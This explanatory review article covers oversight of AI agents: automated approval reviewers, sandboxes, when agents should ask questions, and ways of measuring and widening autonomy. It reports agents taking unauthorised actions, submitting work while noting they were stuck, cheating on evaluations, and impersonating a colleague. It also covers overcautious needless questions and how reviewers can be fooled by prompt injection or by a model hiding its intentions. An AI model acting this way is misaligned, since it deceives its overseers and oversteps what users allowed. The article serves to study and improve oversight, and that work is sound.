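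Who reviews the effects also matters. In the researchers' test of YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could undo them. It undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The test left out the person who would normally review the changes before accepting them, so it measures the agent's own judgment more than YoloFS as a whole.

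Caper adds about half a second to each command it allows, plus about three seconds for the reviewer's decision. It also prevents some useful work. On SABER, agents safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval at all. The 1.0% false-block rate reflects one blocked task out of 102, on a benchmark that Caper's designers built. They also corrected SABER's scoring, though Caper had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring too.

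Caper's biggest limitation is that it can restore only what is in its container. If a command would delete a cloud database, Caper detects only an attempted connection when its network is disabled. If the network is enabled, the database is gone before the reviewer decides. Caper therefore suits work on local files much better than work on live services, where some of the worst accidents happen.

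### Blind spots

An automated reviewer may share the agent's weaknesses, especially if both use the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer when the conversation showed it as something they had just done. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

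This supports using a separate reviewer, as auto mode and Auto-review do, rather than asking the agent to check itself. Tests with prepared examples can also make self-review look better than it is, because the bias was strongest when models judged actions they had produced themselves.

A separate reviewer can still lack the same information the agent lacks. If a project's notes wrongly describe a live database as a test copy, both may treat it as one. Limiting the reviewer's thinking time may also weaken its review. In a study of finished code, OpenAI found that reducing a reviewer's thinking budget hurt its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people.

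Neither company says its reviewer guarantees safety. Reviewers can be misled, as OpenAI's testers found with Auto-review and an outside researcher showed with auto mode in August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

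### The case for restricting data and tools

Simon Willison thinks developers should rely on the sandbox. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, he objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature, and said he wanted firm limits on file access and network connections. He noted that auto mode by default let agents install the outside software a project lists as required. If an attacker has tampered with that software, installing it still looks routine and is exactly what the user wanted.

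Willison hasn't dismissed automated reviewers altogether, but in August he wrote that prompt injection worried him more than accidents. He recommends keeping agents away from any data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published later that month, Willison (2026) endorsed running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping login keys and home folders out of their reach.

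His argument is strongest when someone is deliberately attacking the agent. A reviewer that misses 7% of attacks will let some through, but an agent that has never had access to a password can't leak it, however many times an attacker tries. Withholding the password also protects it from attacks nobody predicted.

Restricting access is harder when the agent needs that access for its job. An agent that answers email, for example, has to read messages from strangers and send replies. Anthropic also describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. If the limits keep the agent from finishing its work, users may turn them off, as many have done with approval prompts.

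A reviewer and a sandbox can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent lists the sites the command needs, the reviewer decides whether they make sense for the task, and the sandbox allows access to the approved sites for that command only. If the reviewer wrongly approves a request, the agent gains brief access to a few sites instead of the whole internet.

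For the most serious actions, a developer can often change the task so that the agent never needs dangerous access. For example, an agent preparing a database migration can write and test the script on a copy of the database that contains no real customer data. A person can then run the finished script on the live database, so the agent never needs the password.

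## Agents that decide when to ask

Software around an agent can block a dangerous command, but only the user knows which of two jobs they meant to cancel. An agent that asked at the right moments could avoid most approval prompts and still consult the user on decisions that need their input. To do this, it has to estimate how likely it is to be right, or how much the user's answer would improve its decision, and weigh that against how disruptive the question would be.

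### What an answer is worth

The threshold rule treats asking as handing over the whole decision. Often one missing detail is enough, and then the agent has to work out which question, if any, is worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory. The value of a question is the expected result of the agent's best action after it hears the answer, minus the expected result of its best action now:

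VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given b. The sum runs over every possible answer y to the question q, where P(y) is the probability of that answer and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent should ask q if VoI(q) is greater than the value lost by asking.

Suppose the agent on the shared cluster finds two jobs that could be the user's, and the first is 90% likely to be the right one. Cancelling the right job is worth $10, and cancelling the wrong one destroys $200 of work. Cancelling the first job now has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $200 = −$11, so without asking, the agent should do nothing, which is worth $0. If it asks which job the user meant, it can cancel the right one and gain $10, so the question is worth $10. If the interruption costs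 the user $3, the agent should still ask.

Now suppose the cluster saves each job's progress, so a wrong cancellation costs only $5. Cancelling the first job is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $5 = $8.50, and asking which job to cancel would add only $1.50. The agent should go ahead without asking, even though it is no more confident than before. Asking "Are you sure you want to cancel a job?" is worth nothing in either case, because the user would say yes and the agent still wouldn't know which job.

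Dong and colleagues had language models supply the probabilities. The model rates how likely each possible intention is, predicts the answers to a few candidate questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. It asks the most valuable question and stops when no question is valuable enough to justify asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned only the alternatives.

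The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. On a mix of animal-guessing and diagnosis tasks, it scored 5.01 when each question lost it 0.05 points, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question lost it 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The model probably overestimated the value of its questions, since accurate estimates would have led it to stop asking. The researchers set the penalties for questions and wrong answers, which a developer would have to estimate.

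### When models hand over a decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the simpler choice between acting and escalating (handing the decision to a person). They gave eight models five kinds of recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a user would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They reported the car dilemmas separately because agents rarely face such choices.

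In each case, the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. It was usually given an accuracy figure, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers used these figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53%, while four of the eight models switched at about 91% or higher. Two of those four had estimates above 100%, so they would probably escalate more than half the time even if their predictions were certain to be correct.

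Under the threshold rule, switching at 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as asking, and switching at 91% makes sense if it is about 11 times as bad. In this test, the models had no information about how bad an error was relative to asking, so neither threshold was a mistake. But a developer who doesn't set a threshold gets whatever the model uses, and an upgrade can change it. Two models from the same Qwen3.5 family had thresholds 25 percentage points apart.

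The researchers also withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but that average hid errors in individual conditions that ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

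With the accuracy figure restored, the researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning, no costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
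| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. Fine-tuning taught the same model to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above one. This brought it close to 100%, even on film preferences, which weren't in its training data.

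This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was given its accuracy, which is the hard part to estimate. Without that figure, the fine-tuned model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%. Even that score depended on extreme cost ratios, where a rough guess is good enough. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A developer who wants an agent to follow the threshold rule should therefore give it a measured accuracy for each type of task rather than rely on the agent's own estimate.

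### Mistakes an agent doesn't suspect

Even when an agent's accuracy has been measured, it can still misunderstand a particular case without realizing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If such an agent were set to ask only when its confidence fell below 75%, it would go ahead without asking. Agents gave the most accurate estimates when they were told to look for bugs in the work.

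Long tasks make estimation harder. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also show that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. For example, if each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the share of runs without errors will be 35% if errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and zero if every run contains exactly one.

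Asking agents to report more about their uncertainty may not help much. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as agents had to report more, and that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice missing information. The researchers removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 database and coding tasks. Agents could question a simulated person, who supplied a detail only if the question was about it. With every detail provided, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved about 39%, the best result of the four models. On the coding tasks, no model solved more than about one in ten.

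The researchers kept only tasks that were nearly impossible without the missing details, so the results are more informative about how agents fail than about how often, and they don't show the failure rate in ordinary work. The two GPT models rarely detected a gap, and on database tasks they asked about only 14% and 23% of the missing details. Claude sometimes detected a gap but carried on. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted an answer.

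### Needless questions

Models can also ask too many questions, and sometimes they still fail to ask the ones that matter. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which object a speaker meant. Before any training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Users who get mostly needless questions will probably start answering them as carelessly as they answer approval prompts.

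Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both recall (R), the share of missing details an agent asks about, and precision (P), the share of its questions that are relevant. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that uncovers four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best score in their tests, 57.5%, on database tasks.

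An agent can ask fewer questions without learning less. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask software users questions that were relevant to the task and that the users could realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Developers could easily overlook whether users can answer. A question about the format of a configuration file doesn't help if the user has never seen such a file, however useful the answer would be.

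### Early and late questions

An agent that asks a good question too late may already have wasted much of its work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of timing, they left a detail out of each task and supplied it at a set point, whether or not the agent would have asked. The missing detail could be a goal (what the agent should produce) or an input (which data it should use).

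The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| When the detail arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
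| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. This makes sense, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. On the coding tasks, learning the goal late still helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can revise code it has already written.

The paper's abstract overstates its results in saying that a clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never asking. The results show this mainly for inputs on the tool-use tasks. With only 28 combinations of model and task, the gap between 25% and 33% could also be due to chance.

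In 300 other sessions, agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results are typical, these questions came too late to correct a wrong goal.

Agents can't ask everything at the start because some missing details become apparent only once work starts. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A sensible agent would confirm the goal first, look at the data, and then ask about each missing detail as soon as it found one.

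### Many agents and one person

When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one fact. It can search past records for the fact, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner than one without. Suppose a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager would accept. If it still has to calculate each supplier's total cost, it can ask now and do the calculations while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, waiting wastes its time, so it may do better to search earlier orders first. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is using its manager's attention well.

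The model also shows that any priority score based on each task alone will sometimes fail to give the best order for answering questions. In one example, task A is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not there. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, by a small margin. If there is also a task C, whose answer is certainly not in the records, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. A company that runs many agents should therefore manage their questions together rather than let each agent rate its own urgency.

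Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three simple rules, such as always asking. Most of that gain came from comparing each search with asking a question, since a version that did this but ignored the other agents had costs only about 1% higher. Coordination mattered more with 48 tasks, where it reduced costs by 12.1%.

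The researchers also tried the policy with real language-model agents. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, coordination saved 11.2%, but the trial had only ten sets of tasks in that setting and the saving varied widely. In the researchers' model, people always answer correctly and agents never guess. In practice, a manager answering the fortieth question of the day may get it wrong, and the agents in Trinh and colleagues' tests did guess.

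### When people disagree about permission

An agent can estimate its chance of being right only if there is a right answer, and people don't always agree on what a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent sent or changed something that the benchmark's rules didn't authorise. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two, even though every model had instructions to ask in such cases.

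Three people then judged 106 possible actions without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. They also reached a majority on whether the agent should ask first for 48 requests that the benchmark treated as clear. In 8 of these, the majority thought it should.

In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's complaint that also has an open internal ticket. Four of the 11 models replied and also commented on the ticket, which the benchmark counts as unauthorised. Some teams would welcome the comment and others would not, and even perfectly accurate confidence wouldn't show which kind of team a model was working for. The organisation therefore has to decide what agents may do without asking. For example, it might let them comment on internal tickets but require them to ask before sending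 anything outside the company. If only actions visible to outsiders count, the rate of unauthorised actions falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

The researchers tested a similar rule on 115 tasks, telling three models to ask before any external action or any change to something the user hadn't named. Unauthorised actions fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13–17 percentage points. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller in real use, because nobody answered the agents' questions in the test, and a real user could reply and let the agent finish.

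Caution without such a rule also leads to needless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions least often, in 5.5% of runs, but it stopped to ask a needless question on 17.3% of the clear tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked needless questions on only 2.6% of the clear tasks, but it took unauthorised actions in 12.4% of runs.

### Does training discourage asking?

If training rewards an agent for completing tasks and gives it nothing for asking, even a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than a question. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models with rewards for correct answers, then gave them unanswerable questions, including problems with essential facts removed. The training reduced how often models answered "I don't know", in some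 cases by 80% or more.

After this training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered "I don't know" to only 8% of unanswerable word problems. When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, it gave that answer to 85%. Its accuracy on solvable problems was up to 7 percentage points lower, depending on the test. The changed training barely worked for the smallest model.

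*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they couldn't properly answer. Such models may still detect that a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had recognized problems as unsolvable, even though they went on to answer them. Claude's habit of submitting work when stuck looks similar.

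These studies tested models that answer questions, and admitting ignorance is easier than asking a useful question halfway through a task. The evidence for agents is less direct. Trinh and colleagues argue that current training doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem, but they didn't compare agents trained with and without completion rewards.

Training that rewards good questions can improve both a model's questions and its task completion. In one experiment, Qwen3 32B gained 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus for covering more of the gaps. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks. *SpeakRL* (2025) similarly improved task completion by rewarding only the quality of clarifying questions.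 In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), models guessed less after training that rewarded them for stopping once they detected that information was missing.

Completion rewards probably discourage agents from asking, but the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could measure it by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, rewarding one only for completion and the other also for well-aimed questions, and then counting how often each guesses at a missing detail. Many of the tasks should need no questions. Every task in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark is missing details, and an agent trained only on such tasks could learn that there is always something to ask.

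## Measuring autonomy in use and widening it over time

How often an agent asks questions is one sign of how much autonomy it has in practice. A developer can also measure how long it works without human involvement, how often people step in, how much of its work they review, and how much help it needs to reach a target.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Minutes from a person's instruction until the agent stops | A slow or stuck agent scores higher than a fast one |
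| Interventions per session | Times a person interrupts, corrects or takes over | It falls when the agent improves, but also when people stop paying attention |
| Share of work reviewed | Actions or results that a person checks | A careless click counts as much as a careful reading |
| Least help needed | The smallest amount of user involvement that lets the agent reach a target | It depends on the tasks, the target and who is helping |

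Running time is easy to collect, but on its own it can make a failed run look fairly autonomous. In one of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, which lasted 22 minutes, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

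### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". It requires a set of tasks, a target such as completing 80% of them, and a standby user, who can be a person or another AI.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the target, it gets the top level, at which the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, the user starts to help in the way an approver would, by allowing or refusing actions, and keeps a log of everything they do.
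3. If that isn't enough, the user adds feedback and preferences in the next round, then shares the work, and finally directs it.
4. Once the agent reaches the target, the evaluators use the log to assign the level that matches the help it needed.

An agent at the lowest level would need five rounds. To save time, evaluators can start at the level they expect and then increase or reduce the amount of help.

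This method can reveal risks that a pass-or-fail test misses. Feng and colleagues point out that some AI companies' safety frameworks test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, or earn its own revenue, without help. An agent that needs one simple approval would fail such a test, although it is about as risky as one that needs none.

The procedure is only a sketch, and the paper reports no trial of it. The result would depend on the helper, since an expert might be able to help an agent finish a task when a novice couldn't. The procedure also measures how much help an agent needs to finish tasks, which may be less than it needs to avoid harm. An agent that completed 95% of its tasks alone and deleted a database during the rest would still be assigned the top level.

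In code inspection, evaluators read the software around the model without running the agent, which takes fewer resources and avoids the risks of deployment. They can see which tools the agent has and whether it must wait for approval before using them. Feng and colleagues consider this a useful first check, but it doesn't show how the agent and user interact. For example, evaluators may not be able to tell from the code how often the model will choose to ask a question. They also can't tell how overeager the agent will be, which depended partly on the model in Qu and colleagues' tests.

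### Anthropic's field study

The largest study of autonomy in everyday use is Anthropic's, published in February 2026. For Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only individual tool calls, so it took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so Claude rated the sampled tool calls for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

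The main Claude Code results compare either two dates or less and more experienced users:

| Measure | Earlier, or less experienced | Later, or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
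| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

The first row covers only one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

According to Anthropic, experienced users may stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and interrupt when necessary. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together, but the figures don't show that individual users changed their behavior. The auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.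 Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are mostly problems with getting the work done, and the study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped.

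Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

In the sample of tool calls from other companies' agents, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, since Anthropic's check of Claude's ratings found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, perhaps because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

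The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as emailing customers, so many runs would include none and some would include a lot. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and all the calls in the sample came from one company's models.

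Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model again did the classification. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Prompts from people who seemed to be experts in the subject led to 12 actions, compared with five for apparent novices. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, where agents presumably have the most autonomy.

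In August, Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default on most plans. The share of sessions without manual approval now reflects that choice as well as users' trust, so later figures on auto-approval would not be comparable with February's.

### Do agents get less autonomy than they can handle?

Anthropic concludes from the February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, and that its own staff succeeded more often on their hardest tasks while intervening less. It also contrasts the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks of nearly five hours.

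To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

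Anthropic acknowledges that its two numbers aren't directly comparable, and the gap between them may not exist. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Claude were seven times as fast, it would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, about as long as the longest turns.

A 50% chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone. METR calculates an 80% horizon too, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both, from METR's data as of October 2026:

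| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Requiring 80% reliability reduces Opus 4.5's time horizon from five hours to 49 minutes. Many tasks need higher reliability than that, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks. Extrapolating the curve through Opus 4.5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of less than a minute. This estimate is too rough to rely on, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

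The newest models have much longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment. These longer horizons make the comparison in Anthropic's study out of date, probably on both sides, since agents in auto mode also run for longer without interruption.

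Long time horizons are hard to measure. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, and Metavert notes that only 5 of those 228 tasks took people that long. Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR didn't treat either as a sound measurement.

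Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon, but a developer deciding how much to delegate needs the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

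Anthropic's other two arguments are also open to question. The longest turns could have grown steadily because people gave Claude bigger tasks or because the product improved, as Anthropic suggests. Opus 4.5 came out during the period, so Anthropic's staff may have intervened less because the models got better. That would mean autonomy was keeping up with capability.

More recent evidence suggests that even the best models' work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Models may well handle more autonomy in everyday coding, where software can test the work and people can reverse it. But the evidence doesn't show that they can handle more autonomy in general,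 because none of these measures accounts for how much harm a mistake would do.

### How much review a target requires

Agents outside coding products may also have less autonomy than Anthropic's figures suggest. According to Anthropic's summary, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. An organisation that supervises its agents still has to decide how much of their work to review.

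Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate this for a medical task. They had 16 agents audit 750 cases, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

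where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores were better at picking out its wrong answers. The researchers chose each threshold to reach 81% on half of the cases, to allow for chance, and tested it on the other half. Without confidence scores, a company would have had to pick cases at random and, by the formula, review almost half of them for either agent.

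The size of the difference depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, made because no clinicians reviewed these cases. If clinicians never made mistakes, the two agents would need nearly the same percentage, 27.2% and 25.6%. Under the 90% assumption, sending a clinician a case the agent got right adds a 10% chance of error, so poor confidence scores do more damage.

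The assumption also means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Even that figure may be too high, given how often people miss errors in other studies of oversight. The 76% target is also low for medical work. The method is more useful than these numbers. A company can measure its own reviewers' accuracy, choose a threshold on one set of past cases, and test it on another. Chatrath and colleagues accept the result only if the lower end of its confidence range clears the target, and they forbid adjusting the threshold afterwards using the same test cases.

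### Earning autonomy on one kind of task

Developers can also widen an agent's autonomy gradually, as it builds a record. Suppose a company's agent handles refunds, and at first a clerk must approve each one. The company records what the agent proposed, what the clerk decided, and whether the refund later proved wrong. If the record is good, the company might let the agent issue small refunds for damaged goods by itself, while the clerk still approves the rest. The company would require approval again after a serious mistake or a change of model.

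The record should cover one kind of task because agents' abilities are uneven. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A good record on the first group would be little evidence that the agent could do the second.

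*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) is a coding agent that makes such adjustments automatically. Before each action, a small statistical model outside the agent estimates whether the developer would want to be asked. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else the change could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Depending on the score, the action runs silently, runs with a note in the summary, or waits for the developer. Three denials on one file make Hedwig more cautious there, while five approvals on another make it ask less often. The developer can withdraw trust from one part of the project without losing the rest of the record, and can set limits that approvals never relax.

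The test of Hedwig was tiny, with 11 operations and invented histories for two developers, one cautious and one permissive. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the operations. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

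A more basic weakness of Hedwig's design is that an approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a tired developer approves everything, the agent gains autonomy it hasn't justified. Hedwig partly addresses this by also tracking corrections, failed tests and how carefully the developer reviews changes. Even so, a company that uses such a system for important actions should base the agent's record on how those actions turned out.

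### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect record proves less than people might expect. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that the record can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of actions, which works well above about 30.

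| Actions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in the next 1,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row shows how many approvals it takes before Hedwig asks less often about a file. That many approvals may be enough for a file the developer can easily restore, but they would be very weak evidence for letting an agent delete things.

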